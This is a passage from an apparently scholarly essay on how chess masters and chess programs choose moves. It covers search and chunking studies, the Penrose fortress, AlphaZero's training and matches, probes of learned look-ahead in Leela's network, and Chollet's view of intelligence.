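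| Group | Players | Positions considered | Average depth | First moves considered | Quality of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's grandmasters | 5 | 35 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| De Groot's experts | 5 | 31 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Swiss masters (2200–2450) | 12 | 58 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Swiss experts (2000–2200) | 12 | 58 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Swiss class A (1800–2000) | 12 | 57 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
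| Swiss class B (1600–1800) | 12 | 34 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

De Groot's grandmasters chose far better moves than his experts after looking at almost the same number of positions. The Swiss masters looked deeper on average than weaker players, by about 0.6 ply for every 200 rating points, but they looked at no more positions than the experts or class A players. They also considered fewer first moves and returned to the same one repeatedly. The longest line calculated, 23 ply, came from a class A player. Gobet suspected that this player could not judge the positions along the way and so did not know when to stop.

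The Swiss masters were rated 618 points higher on average than the class B players, and considered 1.7 times as many positions. At the rate the chess machine Belle gained rating points from searching deeper, it would have needed to search 60 to 100 times as many positions to gain 618 points.

These studies have weaknesses. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that de Groot had tested too few people to detect a moderate difference in search. De Groot also tested two masters who averaged 93 positions, more than any group in the table. Gobet's sample was larger, but he used a single position, which may have been too easy to make masters search hard. A strong player can establish that White is winning without looking more than nine ply ahead.

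### Memory for real and random positions

If masters do not search much more than other players, they must find good moves in some other way. De Groot found a clue in a second experiment. After seeing a position for five seconds, masters could usually put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back in the right place, and weaker players could not.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a class A player and a beginner, using middlegame positions of 24 to 26 pieces from published games. After seeing a position for five seconds, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the same pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. A generally better memory would have helped with both kinds of position,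 so the master's advantage had to come from familiarity with how pieces are arranged in real games.

Chase and Simon proposed that a master remembers a position as a handful of chunks, familiar groups of pieces recognised as units. Short-term memory holds only about five items, so a master who can recall more than 20 pieces must store four or five in each item.

Chase and Simon filmed the same players copying a position that stayed in view, to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Players usually placed pieces from a single glance within two seconds of each other, and paused longer when they glanced at the position again. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds in the memory test as the boundary between two chunks.

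In this theory, chunks help masters choose moves because recognising one brings to mind the moves and plans that usually go with it. Years of practice turn slow reasoning into fast perception, so a master who claims to "see" the right move is describing the process accurately. The theory is consistent with Dreyfus's view that masters notice what matters without counting out moves, but it explains this mechanically, by a large store of patterns.

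The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, which Holding thought was too high. The number depends on whether the same group of pieces counts as a new chunk when it stands elsewhere on the board. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) defended chunking theory against Holding, and experiments support the larger figure. Players find a position harder to recall when it is mirrored, which suggests that they store a pattern together with its location. Gobet later used 150,000 chunks in a computer model to approximate a grandmaster, whereas Deep Blue's chip had about 8,000 patterns.

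The recall experiment had only one player at each level. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups turn up by chance. Remembering a position is also different from choosing a move in it. Gobet acknowledged in 1998 that nobody had written a program that could both reproduce the recall results and play chess, let alone play like a master. So nobody had shown that a store of chunks is enough for master play.

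### Less time to think

Recognition is fast and search is slow, so several researchers tried to separate their effects by studying how players perform with less time. If masters depend mainly on recognition, hurrying them should weaken their play only slightly.

Gobet and Simon looked at matches in which Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once, dividing his thinking time among them. With some extra matches included, his median performance was 2682, according to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. That was about 100 points below his usual level. Gobet and Simon considered the loss small, but critics pointed out that it would have dropped him from first in the world to about tenth.

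Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, found that differences in blitz performance, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in players' ordinary ratings, a correlation of about 0.9. So whatever makes somebody good at slow chess mostly remains when there is hardly any time to search. However, *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) reports that the difference between two players' ratings predicted the result less well as games got faster, both on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. Having less time to search therefore hurt strong players' play at least as much as weak players'.

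Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared how often grandmasters blundered in fast and slow games. The fast games came from six years of a tournament in Monaco, where leading grandmasters averaged under 30 seconds a move. The slow games were between the same players, at about three minutes a move. A move counted as a blunder if a chess program scored it at least 1.5 pawns below its own choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in fast ones. In 40-move games, that is about one blunder per player every five games at the slow speed and every three and a half at the fast one.

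Chabris and Hearst called the increase in blunders substantial and concluded that search matters more than Chase and Simon had thought. Gobet replied that cutting the time to a sixth had raised the number of blunders by only 36.5 percent, which he thought fit the recognition theory better. He added that nobody could say whether the increase was large without figures for weaker players. He also argued that top players more often lose through many small errors, which the method does not detect.

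Engines can help test whether a player who loses little strength under time pressure must rely on something other than search. In Hippke's tests, a sixteenfold cut in search lowered Stockfish 8's rating by only about 100 points when it started from millions of positions per move, but by about 900 points when it was already searching little. The first result shows that a player can rely almost wholly on search and still lose little under time pressure, so Kasparov's results prove little on their own. But a grandmaster considers only a few dozen positions, and should also lose many points if human strength came from search as an engine's does. A loss of only 100 points at that level suggests that the strength comes mostly from something else.

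### Harder positions, more search

De Groot's figures were too low as a general measure of how much masters can search. In *Adaptive expert decision making*, Campitelli and Gobet gave players very complex positions. Stronger players searched more positions and deeper lines than weaker ones, and some totals were ten times those of earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that players adapt, relying on recognition in simple positions or under time pressure and calculating a great deal in difficult positions when they have enough time.

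Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players, including six grandmasters. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, and everybody searched faster than players in the older studies, but the results still supported de Groot's broad conclusions. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler board game than chess to fit a model of search to people's moves instead of relying on what people said. Better players planned further ahead.

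Russek and colleagues (2025) found that online chess players spend longer on a move when deeper calculation would improve it more. Deep Blue did something comparable when it chose the disputed bishop move in game 2 of the 1997 match.

A grandmaster who considers 500 positions instead of 50 still considers far fewer than the billions Deep Blue did. In human players, pattern recognition also helps search. Knowing patterns makes it easier to imagine a line of moves, so a player can search deeper, and easier to judge a position, so the player can stop searching sooner. Gobet thought this could explain why the strongest players sometimes search less than ordinary masters. In one study by the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma, players rated around 2200 considered an average of 52 positions, while an international master and a grandmaster averaged only 23.

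### What players cannot report

The think-aloud figures count only positions that players mentioned. Chase and Simon noted that a player's first perception of the board is too fast to describe and probably out of reach of introspection. So the studies don't answer McDermott's question of how anyone knows that grandmasters are not examining millions of positions without noticing.

Masters' mistakes are better evidence of how they choose moves. Saariluoma gave masters positions with two ways to force checkmate, a short unfamiliar one and a longer familiar one, and the masters usually played the longer one. A program that searches all moves to one depth before looking a ply deeper always finds the shorter mate first. If masters were unconsciously running a search like Deep Blue's, they should have found it too. Their choice makes sense if they recognized the familiar pattern and played the moves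 that went with it.

Dennett's claim was therefore too strong when he made it, since Saariluoma had published this result in 1990. Simon's 1996 view that masters and Deep Blue both combined recognition with selective search still holds, but they did so in very different proportions. Masters use recognition to pick out the few moves worth examining, while Deep Blue used it mostly to score positions that its search had already reached. Whether these are different kinds of process or variations of the same kind is partly a choice of words, but the difference is large enough that we should expect people and engines to fail in different positions.

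### Fortresses

One such place is the fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break even with a large material advantage. In 1970 László Hazai, who was losing to Arshak Petrosian, left his queen where a knight could take it. Petrosian took it, but the pawns then locked from one edge of the board to the other, and his own queen had no way through. He would have won by declining the queen, so people misjudge fortresses too.

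The best-known chess position meant to defeat computers comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, who has long argued that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce, perhaps quantum effects in the brain. The new Penrose Institute published it in March 2017 and said that ordinary players could solve it but computers could not.

White has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. By Shannon's values Black is 29 points ahead, yet the game is a draw. Black's king, queen and rooks are packed against the left edge of the board behind their own pawns, and neither they nor the pawns can move. Only the bishops can move, and all three travel on dark squares, while White's pawns all stand on light ones. The bishops can therefore never attack the pawns or check a king that stays on light squares. White draws by moving the king diagonally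 from one light square to another. White can lose only by making a foolish move, such as taking a rook with a pawn, which frees Black's pieces, or advancing the pawn that keeps Black's king shut in.

After fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, either player can claim a draw. The institute suggested that White might even win. In *Chess position by Roger Penrose*, Shah, an international master, saw at once that White could not lose and decided after ten minutes that White could not force a win either.

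Engines in 2017 badly misjudged the position. Doggers reports in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* that Stockfish 8 still had Black 28 pawns ahead after five minutes. Houdini 5 had Black about 25 pawns ahead after searching 34 ply. Every line it searched ended with Black's extra pieces still on the board, so its evaluation function counted them. The fifty-move rule would not have affected the search until about 100 ply. This resembles the horizon effect, except that the engines missed a lack of progress, which no single position shows, rather than a bad event beyond their search depth.

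The institute blamed the three bishops, which it said created more possibilities than all the computers on earth could search. That is true of the possible sequences of moves, but there are few possible positions. The three identical bishops can occupy their 26 free dark squares in 2,600 ways, and White's king can safely reach 23 light squares. That makes about 60,000 arrangements, which Deep Blue could have run through in under a thousandth of a second. In each of them, whatever Black plays, the king can step to another safe light square. Checking this would prove that Black cannot win, much as the builders of a tablebase find draws. Engines failed because they search for the best score some number of ply ahead, not for such a proof.

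The count also suggests why fewer bishops make the position easier. With one bishop there are about 600 arrangements, and with two about 7,500. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports that the older engine Fritz 13 found the draw within seconds when Black had one bishop, but not in a reasonable time when Black had two. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer Stockfish engine in *Diversifying AI* (2023).

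### Depth or understanding

An engine can score a position wrongly and still choose the right move. Frederic Friedel, who wrote the ChessBase article, expected any engine playing White to hold the draw easily, though he had not tested the older ones. He thought a study he had published in 1992 was a fairer test. In that study, White is far behind in material and can draw only by giving up more to build the fortress, but engines chose another move and lost.

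Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the self-taught program AlphaZero 53 fortresses and similar blocked positions, and it judged fewer than 4 percent of them correctly. After it played practice games from those positions, without being told the answers, it judged 96 percent correctly. When they kept some of the positions back for the test, it still got 88 percent right. But when it practised on one type of Penrose position and they tested it on another, it got only 12 percent right. They concluded that nothing about the puzzles was incomputable, and that the program was weak at positions unlike those it had met before.

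This result counts heavily against Penrose's use of the position, since an ordinary computer program learned to judge it. It is weaker evidence that the program understood the position. A person who sees why the bishops are harmless can add a fourth bishop, or swap the queen for a rook, and know at once that nothing has changed. The 12 percent figure suggests that AlphaZero had learned what certain positions are worth without learning why.

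People find the draw by noticing that some facts about the position will stay true whatever the bishops do, which lets them reach a conclusion about every continuation at once. A search of 100 ply would also reveal the draw, so in that sense the engines' failure was a limit of depth. But search engines of the kind that failed in 2017 had no step for reasoning about every continuation at once, so in this narrow sense they lacked an understanding that an average club player has. This rarely affects their results, because positions with three bishops on the same colour almost never arise, and it is weak evidence about the rest of their chess. A programmer could add the missing step, since the check on 60,000 arrangements is as mechanical as anything else an engine does.

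## Whether programs that learn chess change the argument

Much of the criticism of Deep Blue was that people had written its chess knowledge by hand and that it examined billions of positions for each move. In December 2017 the London AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish while searching about a thousandth as many positions per second. Critics who had objected only to hand-written knowledge and massive search now had to reconsider, and those who still denied that chess programs understand chess needed another reason.

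### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. David Silver, Thomas Hubert and colleagues explain in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that the network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The estimate serves as an evaluation function. The search uses the probabilities to choose which moves to examine, the kind of selection Shannon had in mind for type B programs.

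The search runs many simulations. Each one starts at the current position and works down the tree, and at every step it takes the move with the highest total of

average result so far + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have reached the position, n is the number that then tried the move, and C is a constant. The second part is a bonus for moves that the network rates as probable or that the search has hardly tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the game's result from there, and the program includes that estimate in the average for every move along the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move that the most simulations tried.

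Suppose 100 simulations have reached a position with three possible moves, and C is 1.25. The other numbers are invented too:

| Move | Network's probability | Simulations | Average result | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Bishop | 0.30 | 26 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Pawn | 0.10 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The next simulation tries the pawn move, although the network rated it lowest, because the search has barely explored it. If the new position scores −0.5, the pawn move's average falls to −0.10 and its total to about 0.11, and the search returns to the knight move. AlphaZero gives a move that the network underrates more chances as the search goes on, whereas Bernstein's program discarded every move outside its chosen seven.

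### Learning from the rules alone

At the start of training, the network's settings are random and so are its moves. AlphaZero plays games against itself, running about 800 simulations for each move. For every position, it records the share of simulations that went to each move (π) and the final result of the game (z). It then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of v, the network's estimate of the result. The second gets smaller as the network's move probabilities, p, get closer to those produced by the search. The third discourages large values in the network's parameters, θ.

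Training works because the search usually chooses better than the network does alone. If the network gives a move a probability of 10 percent and the search spends 60 percent of its simulations on that move, training pushes the network towards 60 percent. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

AlphaZero's chess training took about nine hours. Roughly 5,000 of Google's specialised chips played the training games, and 16 newer ones adjusted the network. After four hours, AlphaZero was ahead of Stockfish in test games at one second a move.

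AlphaZero's designers still made many choices, including the shape of the network and how much random noise to add so that the program would try unusual moves, but none of these choices described good chess. The same method, with almost the same settings and a new network for each game, also beat the leading programs at shogi and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong.

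### Two matches with Stockfish

DeepMind announced AlphaZero with a 100-game match, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. After complaints about the conditions, AlphaZero played a longer match.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
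| Time | One minute a move | Three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB of memory for stored positions | 44 processor cores, 32 GB |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, called AlphaZero's 2017 result against Stockfish "not particularly meaningful" in a statement that Doggers printed in *AlphaZero Chess*. Programmers had put a lot of work into teaching Stockfish when to spend extra time on a move, but the match allowed a fixed minute per move, which made that work useless. Romstad also objected that this version of Stockfish was a year old, ran more search threads than anyone had tested properly, and had far too little memory for them. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura compared the match to a laptop playing against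 a Google supercomputer.

José Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and International Master, also objected in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) that DeepMind had published only ten selected games, all AlphaZero wins, and no code. He noted that four hours on thousands of chips equals roughly two years of work for one chip. The full nine hours would come to about five years.

The 2018 match addressed most of the complaints about the playing conditions. Stockfish had normal time controls, plenty of memory and endgame tablebases. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer Stockfish, against one with a strong opening book, and in games that started from the openings used in the 2016 engine championship. It played on four chips, each of which DeepMind compared to a high-end graphics card, so its machine was powerful but not a supercomputer. The two programs' hardware was still too different for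 an exact comparison.

By the formula for expected scores, AlphaZero was about 100 rating points ahead of Stockfish in the first match and 52 ahead in the second, so the conditions of the first match probably exaggerated its lead. ChessBase nevertheless reported that the two results were roughly the same. AlphaZero lost only six games in a thousand in the second match, and it beat Stockfish even when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

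AlphaZero's search was far more selective than Deep Blue's but far less selective than a person's. In three minutes it would examine about 11 million positions, roughly one for every 2,000 that Deep Blue examined, but still about 250,000 times as many as the 44 that de Groot's master considered.

### Leela, and what became of the two methods

DeepMind never released AlphaZero. In 2017 Romstad suggested that volunteers with a large network of computers might be able to train a program like it. Volunteers later did so with Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine that rebuilt AlphaZero's method from the published descriptions. Leela became one of the strongest engines in the world, which is better evidence for the method than any match DeepMind ran itself.

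Silver and colleagues thought AlphaZero's success cast doubt on the common belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. But AlphaZero's approach hasn't replaced alpha-beta search, which is still used by Stockfish, the strongest engine of 2026 and now a regular winner of engine championships. Stockfish's evaluation of positions, however, comes largely from Leela, a program that taught itself chess and scored the positions used to train Stockfish's neural network, NNUE.

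### Human concepts in a self-taught network

If AlphaZero worked out chess for itself, its network might contain nothing that a chess player would recognise. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested this by looking for human concepts in the network. These were the parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written formula, such as king safety and mobility, and 116 simpler concepts, such as whether a player has both bishops.

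For each concept, the researchers fitted a probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network, chosen to match the concept's value as closely as possible. They then tested it on new positions from human games. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is always right. They repeated this for the network's 20 layers and at many points during a million training steps.

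The probes detected many concepts in the network and became much more accurate as training went on. A probe at the middle of the trained network could recover Stockfish 8's overall score for a position with an accuracy above 0.75. When McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's own estimates from piece counts alone, the implied piece values settled close to the ones beginners learn. Material began to matter at about step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility at about step 32,000.

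Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, studied games between versions of the program from different stages of training before he saw these results. He also thought the program had learned the value of material first and king safety later.

The probes' largest errors included twelve positions that they scored far higher for White than Stockfish's formula did, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because the engine's quiescence search will find them. AlphaZero has no quiescence search, so its network has to take some account of the next move itself.

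These results are correlations, as McGrath and colleagues stress. A probe for king safety can detect something that tends to accompany it instead, and finding a concept doesn't show that the network uses it to choose moves. Probes for some concepts, especially ones about pawns, worked poorly or failed. Still, the study shows that a program can have chess knowledge that no person put there.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

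Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked instead for ideas that people lack. They compared the line that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and found patterns in the network's activity that were stronger in the chosen line. They kept a pattern only if they could use it to teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, a test that removed 97.6 percent of them. They also dropped patterns that could be explained equally well by the network's activity on human games or on AlphaZero's own games.

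Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining patterns. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop. The pawn's new position made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. A grandmaster who tried the puzzle moved the bishop straight to its natural square, and later called AlphaZero's move clever. Another idea was to push pawns away from White's own king to gain space. A grandmaster who studied it failed to apply it to a new puzzle.

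All four grandmasters improved, by between one and five puzzles, but the evidence is weak. The later puzzles may have been easier. The researchers compared their student network with one that had studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, but they had no such comparison group for the grandmasters, who may have just got used to AlphaZero's style. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the grandmasters often mentioned that move in their notes before rejecting it. The study is better evidence that some of AlphaZero's ideas make sense to strong players than that anyone has learned chess ideas from it that people didn't already know.

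### Chess without search

All these programs rely partly on search to choose their moves. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), from Google DeepMind, describes networks that play without it. The researchers had Stockfish 16 score the legal moves in the positions of 10 million games, and trained networks with up to 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the scores. The largest network plays the move with the best predicted score. It reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games on the website Lichess without trying out sequences of moves.

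That is roughly grandmaster level, though the number doesn't translate directly into a FIDE rating, because Lichess has its own pool of players and fast games handicap people who need time to calculate. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes Leela's network without search as at least as strong, but puts its Lichess rating at just over 2600, so these ratings are only a rough guide.

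The network plays this well without search, so its play is hard to describe as brute force in the ordinary sense. But Stockfish used search to produce the scores the network was trained on. "Amortized" in the title means that the planning is done in advance, through training, so the network doesn't have to plan again in each game.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by developers of Leela's networks, aimed for playing strength instead of imitating an engine that searches. One of its examples is a fortress, the kind of position that engines had misjudged in 2017. The new network found the only move that draws and correctly scored the position as level. But the developers chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the network gets fortresses right.

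### Looking ahead without a search tree

A network that makes one pass over a position might play well by recognising patterns, as Chase and Simon thought masters do, or by working out future moves internally. Jenner and colleagues looked for this kind of lookahead in Leela's network, which has 109 million adjustable numbers and keeps a separate set of values for each square.

Researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one example, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must take it, then checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal values for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook doesn't move there until later.

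To test this, they changed the position slightly so that the right move was different, recorded the network's values for one square, and copied them into its calculation for the original position. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, those values had been important. Replacing the values for the square where the player's second move would land had a large effect, enough to cut a 50 percent probability for the right first move to about 13 percent. Leaving out the landing square of the first move and the square they had changed in the position, the most influential other square would have cut it only to about 37 percent.

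One part of the network often passes information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking that connection, one of about 1.5 million, would cut a 50 percent probability of choosing the correct move to 18 percent or less. A simple probe could read the player's move after next from the network with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random settings.

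This is much stronger evidence than McGrath and colleagues had, because it shows that changing the information changes the move. But it applies only to hard puzzles that the network gets right, and to one line of play in each. In 83 percent of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the others. Jenner and colleagues also didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they would count as search.

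Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela's network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles in which the right move emerges partway through the network but the network ends up choosing another. The paper attributes this to learned preferences for certain kinds of moves, which can override the look-ahead.

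### What Kasparov saw in AlphaZero

Kasparov had compared Deep Blue to an alarm clock, but he thought much more highly of AlphaZero. In his *Science* editorial *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (Kasparov, 2018), he credited it with a "superior understanding" that let it beat Stockfish while calculating far fewer positions. He was pleased that it played in a dynamic, open style like his own and preferred active pieces to extra material. He argued that ordinary programs reflect their programmers' priorities and prejudices, but AlphaZero programs itself, so "its style reflects the truth".

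Kasparov cares how a program gets its knowledge, which is a consistent reason to treat AlphaZero differently from Deep Blue, but his claim about truth goes too far. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at its reply to a common opening. Two versions strongly preferred a knight move and the other two a pawn move. Chess theory considers the replies about equally good, so the split doesn't show that either preference was wrong, but it does show that AlphaZero's style depends partly on chance in training as well as on chess itself.

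The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who was writing a book about AlphaZero, said in Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *AlphaZero* (2018) that the program excels in positions that require "'feeling', 'insight' or 'intuition'". Dennett thought people talk of intuition when they don't know how something is done, and explaining why AlphaZero's network rates a move highly is harder than following Deep Blue's log.

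### Which objections survive

Searle's objection applies equally to programs that learn chess. His man in the room could carry out the network's multiplications by hand, just as he could carry out Deep Blue's instructions, and would understand chess no better. The objection doesn't depend on who wrote the chess knowledge or how many positions a machine searches. His lesser point, that Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers, is weaker against AlphaZero, because its engineers gave it no advice about good moves.

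Dreyfus was partly right to separate noticing what matters from calculating, since AlphaZero's network picks out promising moves before the search tries them. But AlphaZero also shows that digital computers can do the noticing, which fits his later exception for simulated neurons better than his 1965 report. Jenner's findings complicate the distinction because, in at least some puzzles, what looks like noticing the right move includes working out what happens next. That doesn't show that people do the same, but it makes it harder to rule out unconscious calculation in people just because finding a move feels like perception.

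AlphaZero does two of the things McCarthy wanted from programs. It concentrates on promising moves and applies what it learned in one position to similar ones. It also overtook Stockfish at one second per move, the time McCarthy had proposed for tournaments, though the two programs ran on different machines. But McCarthy mainly wanted to reduce the computing that good play needs, and AlphaZero learned by playing games on thousands of chips for nine hours.

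Dennett and McDermott can argue that AlphaZero supports their view. Its parts only multiply, add and compare numbers, yet researchers have found something close to the concept of king safety in the network as a whole. AlphaZero is also closer than Deep Blue to a machine with general ways of learning, which Block accepted could be intelligent. Nobody thought of its moves in advance, and a network the size of Leela's, with 109 million numbers, is far too small to store an answer for each of Shannon's 10^43 positions.

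### Is training just force spent earlier?

A critic's best reply is that AlphaZero's selectivity comes from playing tens of millions of games. On this view, it uses the same brute force as Deep Blue, but before the game starts. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

That force can be roughly estimated from the number of positions evaluated. In the 2018 match, each of AlphaZero's four chips evaluated about 15,000 positions a second. If the 5,000 chips that played the training games worked at that speed for nine hours, they evaluated about 2.4 trillion positions. Stockfish, at 60 million positions a second, would search that many in about 11 hours, which is less than its thinking time for four games of the match. By this estimate, AlphaZero evaluated far fewer positions in training and play combined than Stockfish did in playing 1,000 games. The comparison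 understates AlphaZero's computation, because its network does much more arithmetic on each position than Stockfish's formula did.

Doing most of the work before the game doesn't settle whether a program understands chess. Human masters also do most of theirs in advance, through years of practice, and nobody concludes that they don't understand the game. A better test is whether the work produces judgement that also applies to new positions. A master's practice does, while a tablebase holds answers only to the positions its builders covered.

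By that standard, AlphaZero comes closer to the master. Ordinary games soon reach positions that no earlier game contained, and AlphaZero's network judges them well. But its judgement is less reliable in unusual kinds of positions, as its failures on an unfamiliar version of Penrose's fortress showed.

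## Whether mastery of one game counts as intelligence

AlphaZero's training method worked for three games, but the network that played chess could do nothing else. Deep Blue and Stockfish are even narrower. Even if a program judged every chess position as well as a master, people could disagree about whether something with a single ability is intelligent.

### Buying skill

François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that no amount of skill at a single task shows intelligence, unless the task is to learn many new tasks. He reasoned that developers can "buy" skill by building in as much knowledge as they like, as IBM's team did with Deep Blue, or by giving a system unlimited practice. He illustrated practice with a lookup program that stores a good response to every situation it has met and, in a new situation, returns the response stored for the most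 similar one. With enough practice this program would master any video game, but its one ability, finding the nearest match, would never improve.

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities they could have applied to many other tasks. Chollet therefore thinks it safe to infer intelligence from a person's chess but not from a machine's. He uses the same reasoning to explain the "AI effect", in which critics stop counting a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine can do it. He thinks people who complain about this are mistaking the programmers' intelligence for the program's, and that the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

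Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The less built-in knowledge and experience a system needs to become good at new tasks, the more intelligent it is, and learning tasks unlike any it has seen counts for more. The system's final strength is not part of the definition. AlphaZero began with little more than the rules, but it needed far more games than any person could play. However, a person comes to chess already able to see, remember and plan, and a comparison using Chollet's definition has to include those abilities.

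### A little intelligence, or none

Other definitions are more favorable to chess programs. In 1968 Minsky defined artificial intelligence as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, and Deep Blue clearly qualifies. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions into one, the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". Deep Blue would score low on that measure, but above zero, which is close to McDermott's view that it was a little bit intelligent.

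Chollet is nearer to this position than his remark about ink suggests, because he treats generality as a matter of degree. His scale starts with programs that face no uncertainty, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game. An endgame tablebase belongs there too. Programs at the next level handle new cases of a familiar kind, and he allows that a program with fixed rules can do this if neither it nor its developers have met the cases before. Deep Blue did so whenever a game left its opening book and reached a position nobody had seen. Chollet keeps the word "intelligence" for the top of the scale, so he and McDermott partly disagree about where on the scale the word begins to apply.

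Allen Newell hoped in 1973 that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need planning, memory and several kinds of learning, as a person does. Deep Blue won without most of these. In 2019, François Chollet concluded that there is "no clear path from the specific to the general", and that computer chess research had taught researchers how to build programs for chess and similar board games but very little else. He also wrote that AlphaZero had found no use outside board games. That was true then, but DeepMind has since adapted the method to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices.

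Chollet's definition has also been criticized. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several definitions of general intelligence and warns that those based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass easily. It also warns that Chollet's may be so narrow that his test, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, measures only a talent for that kind of puzzle. If so, treating success on ARC as proof of intelligence would repeat the mistake people once made about chess.

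### Chess skill and intelligence in people

Psychologists have given chess players intelligence tests for about a century, so Chollet's inference from a person's chess to that person's intelligence can be partly checked. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with a total of 1,779 participants. The average correlation between mental ability and chess skill was 0.24, so differences in ability accounted for about 6 percent of the differences in skill.

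The correlation varied a good deal between groups. For fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, it looked like this:

| Group | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|
| Young players | 0.32 |
| Adults | 0.11 |
| Players without a ranking | 0.32 |
| Ranked players | 0.14 |
| Samples with an average rating of 2000 or more | −0.10 |

The last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Ratings in the ranked samples had a standard deviation of about 148 points, so a correlation of 0.14 means that players one standard deviation better at reasoning would be rated only about 20 points higher on average.

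Burgoyne and colleagues advise caution about these differences. The ranked players were closer together in strength than chess players in general, which lowers a correlation, although a standard correction would raise 0.14 only to about 0.19. Age and ranking also overlapped, since every adult in the studies was ranked and most of the young players were not. Researchers measured nearly all the unranked players with a chess test instead of a rating. Nobody can tell from these data whether reasoning matters less for adults, for strong players, or when skill is measured by ratings.

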